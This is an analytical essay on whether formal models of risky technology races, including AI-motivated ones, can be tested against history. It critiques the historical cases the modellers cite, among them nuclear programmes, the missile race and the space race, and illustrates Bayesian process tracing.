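# Testing Models of Risky Technology Races Against History

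## What the models predict and what would count as a test

A risky technology race is a contest in which competitors such as states, firms or laboratories each try to develop a technology first and can go faster by taking less care, which raises the chance of a disaster that harms them all. The usual example is the American effort during the Second World War to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. It went ahead although some of the physicists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

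Research on risky technology races follows earlier work on patent races and arms races. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, but a firm that loses a patent race loses only its investment. Political scientists have modelled arms races, mostly as contests to accumulate weapons of a known type, where the dangers are war and wasted money. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a race for a new and dangerous technology is different because the technology itself can go wrong. The harm may be much larger than that of an ordinary arms race, but also much less likely. A state also has more control over this risk than over the outbreak of war, because it can choose to go slower.

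Modellers have used these elements to derive conditions that should make races more or less dangerous, and several modellers cite history as support. Whether history can provide that support depends on exactly what the models claim.

### The basic model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) introduced the model from which much of the later work starts. They had artificial intelligence in mind but say the model also applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Several teams compete, each with a fixed capability that represents its talent, money and equipment. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety,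 and if it fails, there is a disaster. A winner with safety 0.8 therefore has a one in five chance of causing a disaster.

The subtraction represents the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that effort spent on safety slows a competitor down or weakens its technology. It also sets the unit of capability. Moving from no safety to complete safety lowers a team's score by exactly one point, so a lead of 0.3 equals the score a team would lose by adopting 30 percent of full safety.

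A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins and succeeds. Enmity measures how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At enmity 0, a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret the values in between as proportions, so at enmity 0.4 a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

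Enmity here depends on the stakes of the contest as well as on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that two bitter rivals each building the next fighter jet have low enmity in this sense, because the loser ends up only slightly worse off than the winner. Bova and colleagues study a rule under which the winner must give away part of an enormous profit, and show that it has exactly the same effect in the model as reducing enmity, even though the rivals' feelings toward each other do not change.

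In the original model the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this too strong for research, where luck matters, and replaced it with a contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' performance into their chances of winning. They limit the race to two states, A and B, and call each state's capability minus its safety its performance. The chance that A wins is

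exp(m × A's performance) / [exp(m × A's performance) + exp(m × B's performance)].

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance whatever anyone does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, a 73 percent chance when m is 10, and a 99 percent chance when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the formula becomes the rule of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret decisiveness as low while nobody knows which line of research will work and high when the new technology is a variation on an existing one.

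### When the better performer always wins

The limiting case is simple enough to work out by hand. It has two competitors who know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by some gap, and the higher score always wins.

Consider the laggard first. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − enmity) multiplied by the leader's safety, since it values the leader's success at 1 − enmity and that success happens with a probability equal to the leader's safety. To win, it would have to make up the gap by being less careful than the leader. Its own safety could then be at most the leader's safety minus the gap, and because a winner's payoff equals its safety, that is also the most it could gain. Overtaking pays only if

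leader's safety − gap > (1 − enmity) × leader's safety,

which rearranges to: leader's safety > gap / enmity.

The leader can take precautions up to gap/enmity without provoking a challenge, so its safety is the smaller of 1 and gap/enmity. The laggard's safety is (1 − enmity) times the leader's. When the gap is smaller than the enmity, this makes their scores equal, and the threat of a challenge stops the leader from adding another precaution.

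| Enmity | Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 33% |

Doubling the gap and halving the enmity have the same effect on the leader. A historian who found a fairly careful leader therefore could not tell from its care alone whether it felt secure or did not much mind losing. This is an example of the identification problem, in which several combinations of causes would produce the same observed behaviour.

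The laggard is always less careful than the leader, but in this version its carelessness does no direct harm because only the winner gets to use the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an extension in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Safety then falls further, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them.

When the gap is zero, the formula gives zero safety and certain disaster. This result follows from assuming that the slightest edge decides the contest, and adding any luck makes it less extreme. It would therefore be odd to read the result as a forecast about evenly matched rivals.

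### Five comparative predictions

A comparative prediction is a claim about which way behaviour changes when one condition changes and the others stay fixed. The two models yield five main ones.

1. Greater enmity lowers safety.
2. When competitors know each other's capabilities, a smaller gap between leader and laggard lowers safety.
3. Greater decisiveness raises the risk of disaster.
4. Openness about capabilities raises the risk in highly decisive races between bitter rivals and lowers it in less decisive ones.
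5. More competitors raise the risk, in most circumstances.

The effect of enmity holds whatever the competitors know about one another, but the prediction about closeness holds only if they can see the gap between them and respond to it. Under secrecy, a state knows only its own capability. The models then predict that weak states will cut corners because they reasonably guess that they are behind, while strong states will be careful.

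Decisiveness matters because a state will not give up safety for an advantage that hardly improves its odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know their rivals' capabilities, risk is negligible at very low decisiveness and always rises as decisiveness increases. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations of the range between these extremes, risk rises steeply, then declines slightly once decisiveness (m) passes about 20.

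Openness can raise or lower the danger. If capabilities are public, competitors who turn out to be far apart have less reason to cut safety, while those who turn out to be close have more. If each competitor knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that do not know even their own capability. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of n such teams chooses the same level of safety. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by an amount that depends on μ, the top of the range from which the teams draw their capabilities, but it also adds to the danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Balancing these two effects gives a safety level of μ/(n × enmity), capped at 1.

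For two teams, with μ at 1.5 and the higher score always winning, their formulas give a 25 percent chance of disaster at enmity 1 if nobody knows any capability, 50 percent if each team knows only its own, and 52 percent if everything is public. At enmity 0.5 the three figures are 0, 33 and 30 percent. Openness is therefore more dangerous than secrecy at the higher enmity and safer at the lower, a reversal the theory allows, but the difference is only two or three percentage points. It is hard to imagine a historical record that could detect an effect of that size. Complete ignorance makes a much larger difference, but teams rarely know nothing about their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar reversal as decisiveness varies. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, openness is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

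Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams always increases the danger when capabilities are public or wholly unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to about half a percent.

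### Where the models disagree

Other modellers have changed the assumptions, and some of the predictions have not survived the change.

Closeness is the clearest case. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A closing gap then increases the risk, as in the original model. But if the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it cuts corners and uses the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The original model cannot produce this result because its teams cannot wait.

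If a historian found a laggard that caught up with its rival and became more careful, that would count against Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. It would count in favour of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model only if the historian could also show that enmity had been high.

The models also disagree about the effect of the number of competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two is the worst number, provided that nobody values winning more than they fear catastrophe. In Polborn's model, each competitor chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. If the competitor with the loosest restraints crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance, catastrophe follows for everyone. In equilibrium all choose the same level, and the preferences of the most reckless competitor determine whether a given level can hold. An extra rival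 makes it less likely that a little more strength will win the contest, while the harm from being wiped out stays the same ("dead is dead", in Polborn's phrase).

In Polborn's example, danger rises in proportion to looseness and the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe. When the contest is highly decisive, the formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. If the contest is a tenth as decisive, the chance with two competitors is about 7 percent. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by everybody is always an equilibrium too, so the model would be compatible with many possible outcomes.

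*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gets the opposite result about the number of competitors. Gan models companies that divide their computing power between making AI more capable and other uses, and that compete for a commercial prize by arriving early. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five.

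Gan and Polborn differ mainly in how danger adds up across competitors. In Gan's main version, each company contributes an equal fraction of the industry's total hazard, so a company in a larger field takes into account a smaller part of the danger its own speed creates. In Polborn's, the competitor furthest out creates the whole danger, both for itself and for everyone else. When Gan instead lets every additional company add a fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. So the claim that "more competitors make a race more dangerous" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether the danger comes from the winner, the most reckless competitor, or all of them together.

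Whether a firm knows its rival's capability and how quickly it learns that the rival has stopped are separate questions about openness. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the second question for two firms. In their model, a firm keeps advancing until it stops for good, and the danger depends on the most advanced firm. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends between a floor, where a monopolist would have stopped, and a ceiling, where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop. Tying profits more closely to relative position raises the ceiling. With the parameters of one of their examples, the ceiling rises from about 1.0 units of development time, when position does not matter, to about 3.5.

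If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain. But Fudenberg and Koh show that faster detection does not always help. When each firm moderately doubts that its rival would ever stop, faster detection means a firm loses little by waiting to see its rival stop first. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop together. Even faster detection then restores the incentive to stop.

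Gan uses "openness" differently, to mean that every company publishes its research findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Test publicity, inspections and shared science are therefore three different treatments, and a historical study that grouped them together as "transparency" would test none of these models.

Two of the later models predict, unlike the original, that safety improvements can lead competitors to take more risks. Stafford and colleagues find that the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer can shrink or even reverse if competitors are not yet deploying them, because the improvement tempts them to start. In Gan's calculations, when every company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies race faster, increasing the share devoted to capability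 research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent.

The predictions about enmity and decisiveness look like the best ones to test. Greater stakes and greater decisiveness each have the same direction of effect in nearly all of these models, though Fudenberg and Koh establish this only for the ceiling. Good evidence against either prediction would count against the whole family of models. Evidence about closeness or numbers could at most help to choose between models, and only if the researcher knew which model's assumptions the episode satisfied.

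### Assumptions, comparisons and levels

A test might aim at any of three things, and it is a common mistake to hit one and claim another.

Historians might test a model's assumptions by asking whether precautions took extra time, whether a disaster would have hurt the winner as badly as the loser, and whether only the winner's technology could go wrong or any laboratory in the race could have an accident. They can investigate these questions within a single programme, using schedules, budgets and accident reports. But confirming an assumption does not confirm the predictions derived from it. For example, the Manhattan Project physicists' worry about igniting the atmosphere shows that racers can face a shared danger, but not that the Americans would have been less careful if the Germans had been closer behind.

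A test might instead aim at a comparative prediction. This requires either at least two races that are alike in most respects or a single race before and after some change. The researcher doesn't need to measure enmity or safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and only needs to show that enmity was higher and care lower in one situation than in the other, and that nothing else relevant differed, which is usually the hard part.

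A test might instead aim at a predicted level of risk, such as the 67 percent in the first row of the table above. This is much harder, because the researcher would have to express the gap on the model's scale, as a share of what a team would have given up to be completely safe, and no archive contains that number. A single race would also be too few. A race with a 67 percent risk would still end safely one time in three, so one safe ending is only weak evidence against the prediction. Five independent races at that level would all end safely only about once in 250 tries, so five safe endings would be good evidence against it, if the researcher could find five such races and be sure that no sixth was missing from the record.

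The percentages in Gan describe a scenario, as Gan says plainly, and are not predictions of this sort. None of them is an estimate from past races. Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three companies as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the speed of the race, then adjusted the decisiveness of the contest until the model reproduced that speed. The exercise can yield comparisons within the scenario. For example, the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent if the contest is half as decisive.

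Some quantities in the models are much better documented than others. The number of competitors is easy to count once secret programmes have come to light. Budgets, staff lists, production figures and the dates of first tests allow at least a rough estimate of the gap in capability. Intelligence estimates record what each side knew about the other, if governments release them. The evidence on safety is patchier and consists of skipped tests, waived rules, accepted delays and reported accidents. There is no record of the probability of disaster itself, only of the outcome and of people's opinions about the probability.

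Enmity is hard to measure for a different reason. Diplomatic records show hostility, but enmity in the models means how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a shared catastrophe, and officials rarely had reason to record that comparison.

Decisiveness may be the hardest of all to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who also sort four historical episodes into a table of high and low risk, concede that it is difficult to quantify. They propose to infer it from how certain the participants sounded about the pace of research. I'm not persuaded that this proxy works, because decisiveness concerns certainty about who will win, not about whether the technology will work. A scientist could be sure that a weapon will be ready in three years and still think that being a month ahead makes no difference.

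Any historical test also faces five obstacles. A race that ended in a great enough catastrophe would have left few records or nobody to read them, so the surviving cases are bound to look safer than races in general (survivorship bias or, where the catastrophe would have left no observers, the anthropic shadow). The models depend on what competitors believed about the danger and about each other, and people often don't record such beliefs or record them to persuade somebody. Governments and firms hide dangerous programmes, and accidents in them, sometimes for decades. Only a handful of races have been for technologies that could harm everyone, and they differ in nearly every condition that the models would hold fixed. Finally, the models treat each competitor as a unitary actor with one set of goals, whereas real decisions came out of bargaining among ministers, officers and scientists who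 wanted different things.

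## Historical cases that modellers have cited

Of the modellers discussed so far, Emery-Xu and colleagues make the most use of history. In a section headed "Empirical Illustrations", they sort four episodes by two conditions from their model: whether the laggard was close behind a capable leader or far behind, and whether the competitors' capabilities were private or public. They label the risk the laggard took in each episode as low or high, and all four labels agree with the model.

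### How the model produces the four labels

The model predicts that weak states cut corners under secrecy. A state far behind a capable leader should therefore be reckless, while a state just behind should be careful because it is also capable. Without secrecy, the model predicts the opposite for both states.

The table illustrates the size of these effects using the paper's formulas for a race that the better performer always wins. It assumes an enmity of 0.5, capabilities that range from 0 to 1.5, and a leader with a capability of 1.5. It shows the safety level that the formulas imply for a laggard with a capability of 1.4 (close) or 0.3 (far), next to the paper's own labels and cases.

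| Capabilities | Laggard | Laggard's safety in the example | Authors' label for risk | Authors' case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Close | 0.93 | Low | South Africa's nuclear weapons |
| Private | Far behind | 0.20 | High | Missile race |
| Public | Close | 0.10 | High | Space race |
| Public | Far behind | 0.50 | Low | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The pattern depends on enmity. When enmity is 0.9, the distant laggard chooses a safety level of 0.16 if capabilities are private and only 0.10 if they are public, so publicity no longer makes it more careful. Anyone checking the table against history would therefore need to know how high enmity was in each case. The paper discusses enmity in some of the cases but doesn't code it.

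Safety is also the only thing a state chooses in this model. It cannot stay out of the race or raise its budget. The authors acknowledge this and suggest adding both choices in future work. Testing the model therefore requires evidence about precautions, and the four cases contain very little of it.

### The missile race and the space race

In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles they had. Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States adopted a risky strategy because it thought itself weak. As evidence, they cite the growth of the US arsenal from 40 missiles in 1961, when the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, to more than 1,000 by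 1965.

A large arsenal may well make war more likely, but that is the danger of an ordinary arms race, which the authors distinguish from the danger in their model. They report no skipped test or waived safety rule. The timing also weakens the example, since the United States built more than nine-tenths of those missiles after it had learned that it was ahead. Decisions made during the scare might account for some of the later production, but the authors do not show this.

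A more serious problem is that the episode doesn't match the model's private scenario, in which a state knows its own capability but has no specific information about its rival. American officials had specific information that was wrong. According to the paper, Soviet leaders hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give up, as the model predicts when capabilities are public. The Americans sped up instead, which fits the private row of the table, but giving up would have fitted the public row, so it is hard to see what American response would have counted against the model.

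The authors cite the space race as an example of close rivals who can see each other's progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik I, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed American satellite project. The United States launched its first satellite in January 1958, and the authors infer from the four-month interval that the gap was small. But American officials could not have been responding to that interval in October 1957, because nobody yet knew how long it would be.

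All of this is evidence of hurry, but the paper does not say whether engineers had dropped any precautions before the failed American launch it mentions in December 1957. An Army team, not Vanguard, launched the satellite that reached orbit the following January. Its rocket was derived from one that the Army had been flying since 1956, so the quick success may owe more to existing hardware than to skipped precautions. The paper concedes in a footnote that the space race probably carried less risk than many other technology races. Its example of the space race's dangers is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened in 1986.

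A failed launch also does no harm to the rival, whereas a disaster in the model harms everyone. This difference does not rule out the comparison, because in an extension of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, competition can still push states into taking excessive risks when a disaster mainly hurts the state that causes it. Launch failures could therefore be useful evidence if someone compared American precautions before and after Sputnik. However, Sputnik both made Soviet capability public and changed American views of who was ahead, so it would be hard to separate the effects of these two changes.

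The missile race and the space race are not independent cases, because they involved the same two rivals in the same years, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile. They are also the only two cases labelled high risk in the table. One could explain the whole table without the model's gap or state of information, by saying that the superpowers competed fiercely with each other and that other states had less at stake.

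### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons from the 1970s and dismantled them in 1990–91. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify it as a low-risk case of a close competitor with private capabilities. They cite as evidence that South Africa put secrecy ahead of speed, that its rivals did not start programmes in response, and that other governments reacted only moderately because they did not know how far it had got. This evidence concerns the spread of weapons and the diplomatic response to them, not the chance of an accident.

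It is also unclear which gap was supposed to be small. The paper mentions the hostility of the two superpowers, which were decades ahead of South Africa. It also mentions rivals who did not know how far behind South Africa they were, presumably its neighbours, which had no nuclear weapons programmes. The gap was large on either reading.

South Africa never built a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off nuclear fusion, but the authors write that it assembled its first in 1979. This error makes South Africa look more advanced than it was. According to *Arsenal and Missile Types*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy organisation, South Africa made six gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of enriched uranium into another, with estimated yields of 10 to 18 kilotons each. The Nuclear Museum compares the design to that of Little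 Boy, the bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima. Lewis, in *Revisiting South Africa's Bomb*, describes plans for three "boosted" devices, in which a little fusion fuel would have increased the yield, but these would not have been hydrogen bombs either.

The date is about right. A review in Litera of a book on the programme dates the first armed device to November 1979 and the first weapon that met military standards to 1982.

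The error does not affect the paper's point about secrecy, but it does matter for the gap. A hydrogen bomb in 1979 would have put South Africa in a very small group of states, while a gun-type bomb repeated what the United States had done in 1945. The paper also dates the anthrax leak from a Soviet germ-weapons facility in Sverdlovsk to April 1982, but it happened in April 1979. That mistake is harmless because the paper uses the leak only as an example of a dangerous release.

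South Africa's secrecy was also incomplete, since the superpowers knew that it had a programme and lacked only the details. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, the Soviet Union was apparently alarmed enough in 1976 to raise the programme with the United States, and it allegedly considered a pre-emptive strike on the enrichment plant. In 1977 satellites exposed a test site in the Kalahari, and South Africa called off the test. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes a strategy approved in 1978 of neither confirming nor denying that the country had the bomb. If the country came under threat, the government would consider telling the United States or other powers privately, and then demonstrating the weapon in public.

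The same chronology records that Armscor, the state arms company that took over the building of the weapons in 1979, found no adequate assurance that the early device would not go off by accident. About three years then passed before the first weapon met military standards. A historian could investigate whether Armscor spent much of that time making the weapon safer. If it did, South Africa accepted a delay for the sake of safety, which is what "low risk" ought to mean in this model. The test would still be imperfect, because an accident would have hurt South Africa far more than any competitor.

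### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most states don't race for nuclear weapons because everyone can see how far behind they are. They point out that even technically able countries such as Argentina and Brazil have held back, and they treat North Korea as an exception, which they explain by high enmity.

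Low risk here means that most states never entered a race. The model cannot predict that, because it begins with two states already competing. It could at most predict how carefully a distant laggard would work once it had a programme, and North Korea would be the case to study for that.

The authors also mention that a state might hold back because of the technology the treaty offers in exchange, or because pursuing a bomb would risk international retaliation. Either could keep a state from racing even if it were close to the leaders. In a separate model, Stafford and Trager (2022) trace the treaty's success partly to the exchange of technology for restraint. Trager also co-wrote the table, so he has used the same treaty to support two mechanisms. They are compatible, but we cannot tell from the treaty's success how much each contributed.

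Argentina and Brazil are odd examples for another reason. Both joined the treaty only in the 1990s, after running nuclear programmes outside full international inspection. Each arguably worried more about the other than about the superpowers, and the gap between them was small.

Capabilities may not be public under the treaty either. Kaplow argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022) that members are often uncertain whether other members are complying. Outsiders may know roughly how many warheads the established nuclear powers have but still miss a signatory's secret programme.

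### Certainty about the atomic bomb

The authors do not code decisiveness for any of the four cases, but they apply their proxy for it, how certain the participants sounded, to the American atomic bomb programme. They note that estimates of the critical mass (the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction) ranged from 44 tons to one pound in 1939–40, when physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending then rose sharply, reaching 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944.

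These figures come from Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, which, like the paper citing it, presents the 44 tons as an estimate for uranium-235, the rare isotope that can fuel a bomb. But the French physicist Francis Perrin calculated that figure in 1939 for natural uranium, which is less than 1 percent uranium-235. The one pound was an estimate for the nearly pure isotope by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain. Peierls apparently had not considered such a bomb until Frisch approached him in early 1940, according to the American Physical Society's *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*. The drop from tons to a pound therefore came largely from the idea of using nearly pure uranium-235, so the range does not measure uncertainty about a single quantity.

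Confidence in the bomb also grew faster than the accuracy of the estimates behind it. Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams, but the modern value is about 46 kilograms (American Nuclear Society, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (Pearson, 2024) traces the error to a guess about how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. In July 1941 a British report estimated that a plant for making uranium-235 bombs would cost $20 million. Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

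The model depends on what competitors believe, so the argument can hold even if their confidence was mistaken. A bigger problem is that competitors can become more certain that a bomb is feasible without placing more value on a small lead, as happened in the Soviet programme. Ord reports that the programme expanded immediately after Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was feasible. By then the race to be first was over. If certainty can raise effort even after that race has ended, the rise in American effort by 1942 does not show that decisiveness had gone up.

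The paper also treats open publication as a sign that scientists were not yet giving up safety for advantage, but in its model, openness about capabilities is separate from care in building the technology. The timing does not fit well either. According to Ord, the physicist Leo Szilard was pressing colleagues from early 1939 to keep results secret, and Germany held a secret meeting on fission that April, when uncertainty was near its greatest.

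The modellers' most important claim for their model is that American spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance. They give no figures for this and rely on the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945 despite the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs assigns 60 percent to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, 20 percent to the plutonium plant at Hanford and 4 percent to the Los Alamos laboratory, and it has no line for safety. The project did spend money on safety. For example, engineers built the plutonium separation plant to run by remote control with closed-circuit television to protect workers from radiation. That expense is included in the cost of the plant, and a historian would have to separate out such expenses item by item before anyone could say whether the share for safety rose or fell.

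### Illustrating a model and testing it

Emery-Xu and colleagues call these cases illustrations, so it would be unfair to judge them as tests. A single case is enough to show that something a model describes can happen. But a test has to be able to fail, so a researcher who wants to test the model needs to say in advance what would count against it and then look where such evidence might turn up.

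Some of the cases are reasonable illustrations. The missile race shows that a state that believes it is behind may speed up when its rival expects it to give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* includes a case closer to the risk in the models. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could then start a nuclear war. His acceptance of a danger to both sides in return for a military advantage is good evidence that leaders can face a safety-performance trade-off, which is one of the models' assumptions. It does not show that he would have kept tighter control if the Soviet Union had been weaker or less hostile.

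Emery-Xu and colleagues go a little beyond illustration when they write that their analysis can explain the behaviour of laggards in a number of cases. To support an explanation, the cases would have to let readers separate the effects of the model's conditions from each other and from everything else. The gap, the state of information, enmity and decisiveness, with two values each, make sixteen combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Because they do not code enmity or decisiveness, it is unclear which combinations the cases cover. There is also only one case for each pairing of gap and information, so a reader cannot tell the effect of the pairing from the peculiarities of the country.

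Emery, Park and Trager also appear to have chosen the cases after they built the model. Their preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), already presented the model and its main results, with artificial intelligence as the subject. It mentions the Manhattan Project but has no table of cases. Old events can test a new theory if a fixed rule selects them, but the published paper gives no such rule.

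Suppose the model were worthless, so that each case had an even chance of fitting it. If someone unfamiliar with the model picked one case for each row of the table, all four would fit about 6 percent of the time, and a complete match would be fairly impressive. If the modellers could choose among three candidates for each row, they could fill the table with fitting cases 59 percent of the time, and with five candidates, 88 percent of the time. There is no sign that Emery-Xu and colleagues searched for matches in this way. But people who know what a model predicts tend to think first of the episodes that fit, which has much the same effect.

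The paper discusses the race for the atomic bomb at length but leaves it out of the table. The programmes were secret, and the United States was by far the most capable competitor. According to the model, a highly capable state that knows only its own capability should be especially careful, yet the Manhattan Project is the paper's main example of a state that cut corners. One possible reply is that the Americans feared Germany was ahead, but the private scenario doesn't include beliefs about a particular rival.

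Ord's report could provide a fairer selection of cases. It lists when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each acquired the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile. By those dates, the followers were between 1 and 26 years behind the first country. A researcher could take every follower as a case, leaving out Britain's missiles because it bought them from the United States. The researcher would then record what each country knew and what precautions it took before comparing the results with the model. This would give eleven cases chosen without regard to whether they fit the model, though they would overlap a good deal because the same few states recur.

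## Drawing conclusions from a handful of cases

Historians will never have enough races to compare every combination of gap, enmity, decisiveness and information. But a single race contains hundreds of meetings, orders and letters, which may help distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outcome. Political scientists use the term process tracing for testing explanations of a single case against evidence about each step that led to the outcome. For a skipped safety check, that means asking who proposed to skip it, what they knew about the rival at the time, and what they did when that information changed.

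### Weighing one document

Take an invented example. A weapons programme skipped a safety check, and a historian has two explanations. According to the race explanation, the managers skipped it because they feared that a rival would finish first. According to the bureaucratic explanation, they had promised their ministry a date and would have skipped the check even without a rival. The historian considers the two equally likely, then finds a memo in which the director gives fear of the rival as the reason. In the historian's judgement, such a memo would exist with probability 0.6 if the race explanation is right and 0.2 if the bureaucratic one is. Bayes' rule then gives

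new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.2) = 1 × 3,

or 3 to 1 in favour of the race explanation, a probability of 75 percent.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend this way of reasoning about case studies. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a memo with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 would move the odds just as far. A document that both explanations predict equally well doesn't change the odds. If the historian next finds a test log confirming that nobody ran the check, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because both explanations are meant to account for that fact. The three years that Armscor took to turn its first device into a usable weapon would also barely change the odds, because technical trouble would explain the delay about as well as concern for safety would.

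Not finding a memo is also evidence. If the archive is complete, the memo's absence has probability 0.4 under the race explanation and 0.8 under the bureaucratic one, so even odds become 1 to 2. If half of all such memos were lost at random, finding one still multiplies the odds by 3, because both probabilities of finding it fall by half, to 0.3 and 0.1. But the probabilities of not finding one become 0.7 and 0.9, which moves even odds only to 7 to 9. Random gaps in an archive therefore weaken arguments from silence much more than arguments from surviving documents. Deliberate removal is worse, since it may take out the very documents needed to distinguish the explanations.

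How strongly the memo supports the race explanation also depends on which other explanations the historian considers. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to treat the evidence as the fact that a particular person made a statement, and to ask why that person would have made it if each explanation were true. Directors who are late for ordinary reasons may well blame a rival, because ministries accept that excuse. Suppose the historian adds this pretext explanation, starts with equal odds on all three, and judges that the memo would have a probability of 0.6 if the pretext explanation were true. The race and pretext explanations then each have a probability of 43 percent, and the bureaucratic one has 14 percent.

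Fairfield and Charman give a real example of how much the choice of alternatives matters. In 2005, Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield had attributed this to the president's public appeal to equality during an election campaign. Informants from the governing coalition told her that it had considered repeal several times before and given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony about a thousand times more likely under her explanation than under one that credits Chile's consensual institutions, because those institutions had not changed. They judge it only about twice as likely under her explanation as under a third, that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much money in the subsidised assets.

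They measure the weight of evidence in decibels, so that each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 10. They suggest about 30 decibels, or 1,000:1, as the level for decisive evidence. The director's memo is worth about 5 decibels, so it would take seven independent memos of the same weight to reach 30. If a deputy wrote the second memo after reading the first, the historian might expect it with probability 0.9 under the race explanation and 0.8 under the bureaucratic one. The second memo would then raise the odds only from 3:1 to about 3.4:1.

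Older guides to process tracing sorted evidence into types of test. An explanation fails a "hoop test" if something it requires is missing, as the race explanation would if the managers had never heard of a rival. It passes a "smoking gun" test if the historian finds evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true. Humphreys and Jacobs, in the *Supplementary Materials* to their article *Mixing Methods*, restate these tests as probabilities and show that how much a result should change a researcher's view depends on what the researcher believed beforehand. Suppose the race explanation predicts a document with probability 0.9 and the alternatives with probability 0.5, and the document isn't there. A historian who began at even odds should now give the race explanation a 17 percent chance, while one who began 99 percent sure should still be 95 percent sure. Two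 competent historians can therefore read the same file and still disagree, especially if one of them built the model and started out confident in it.

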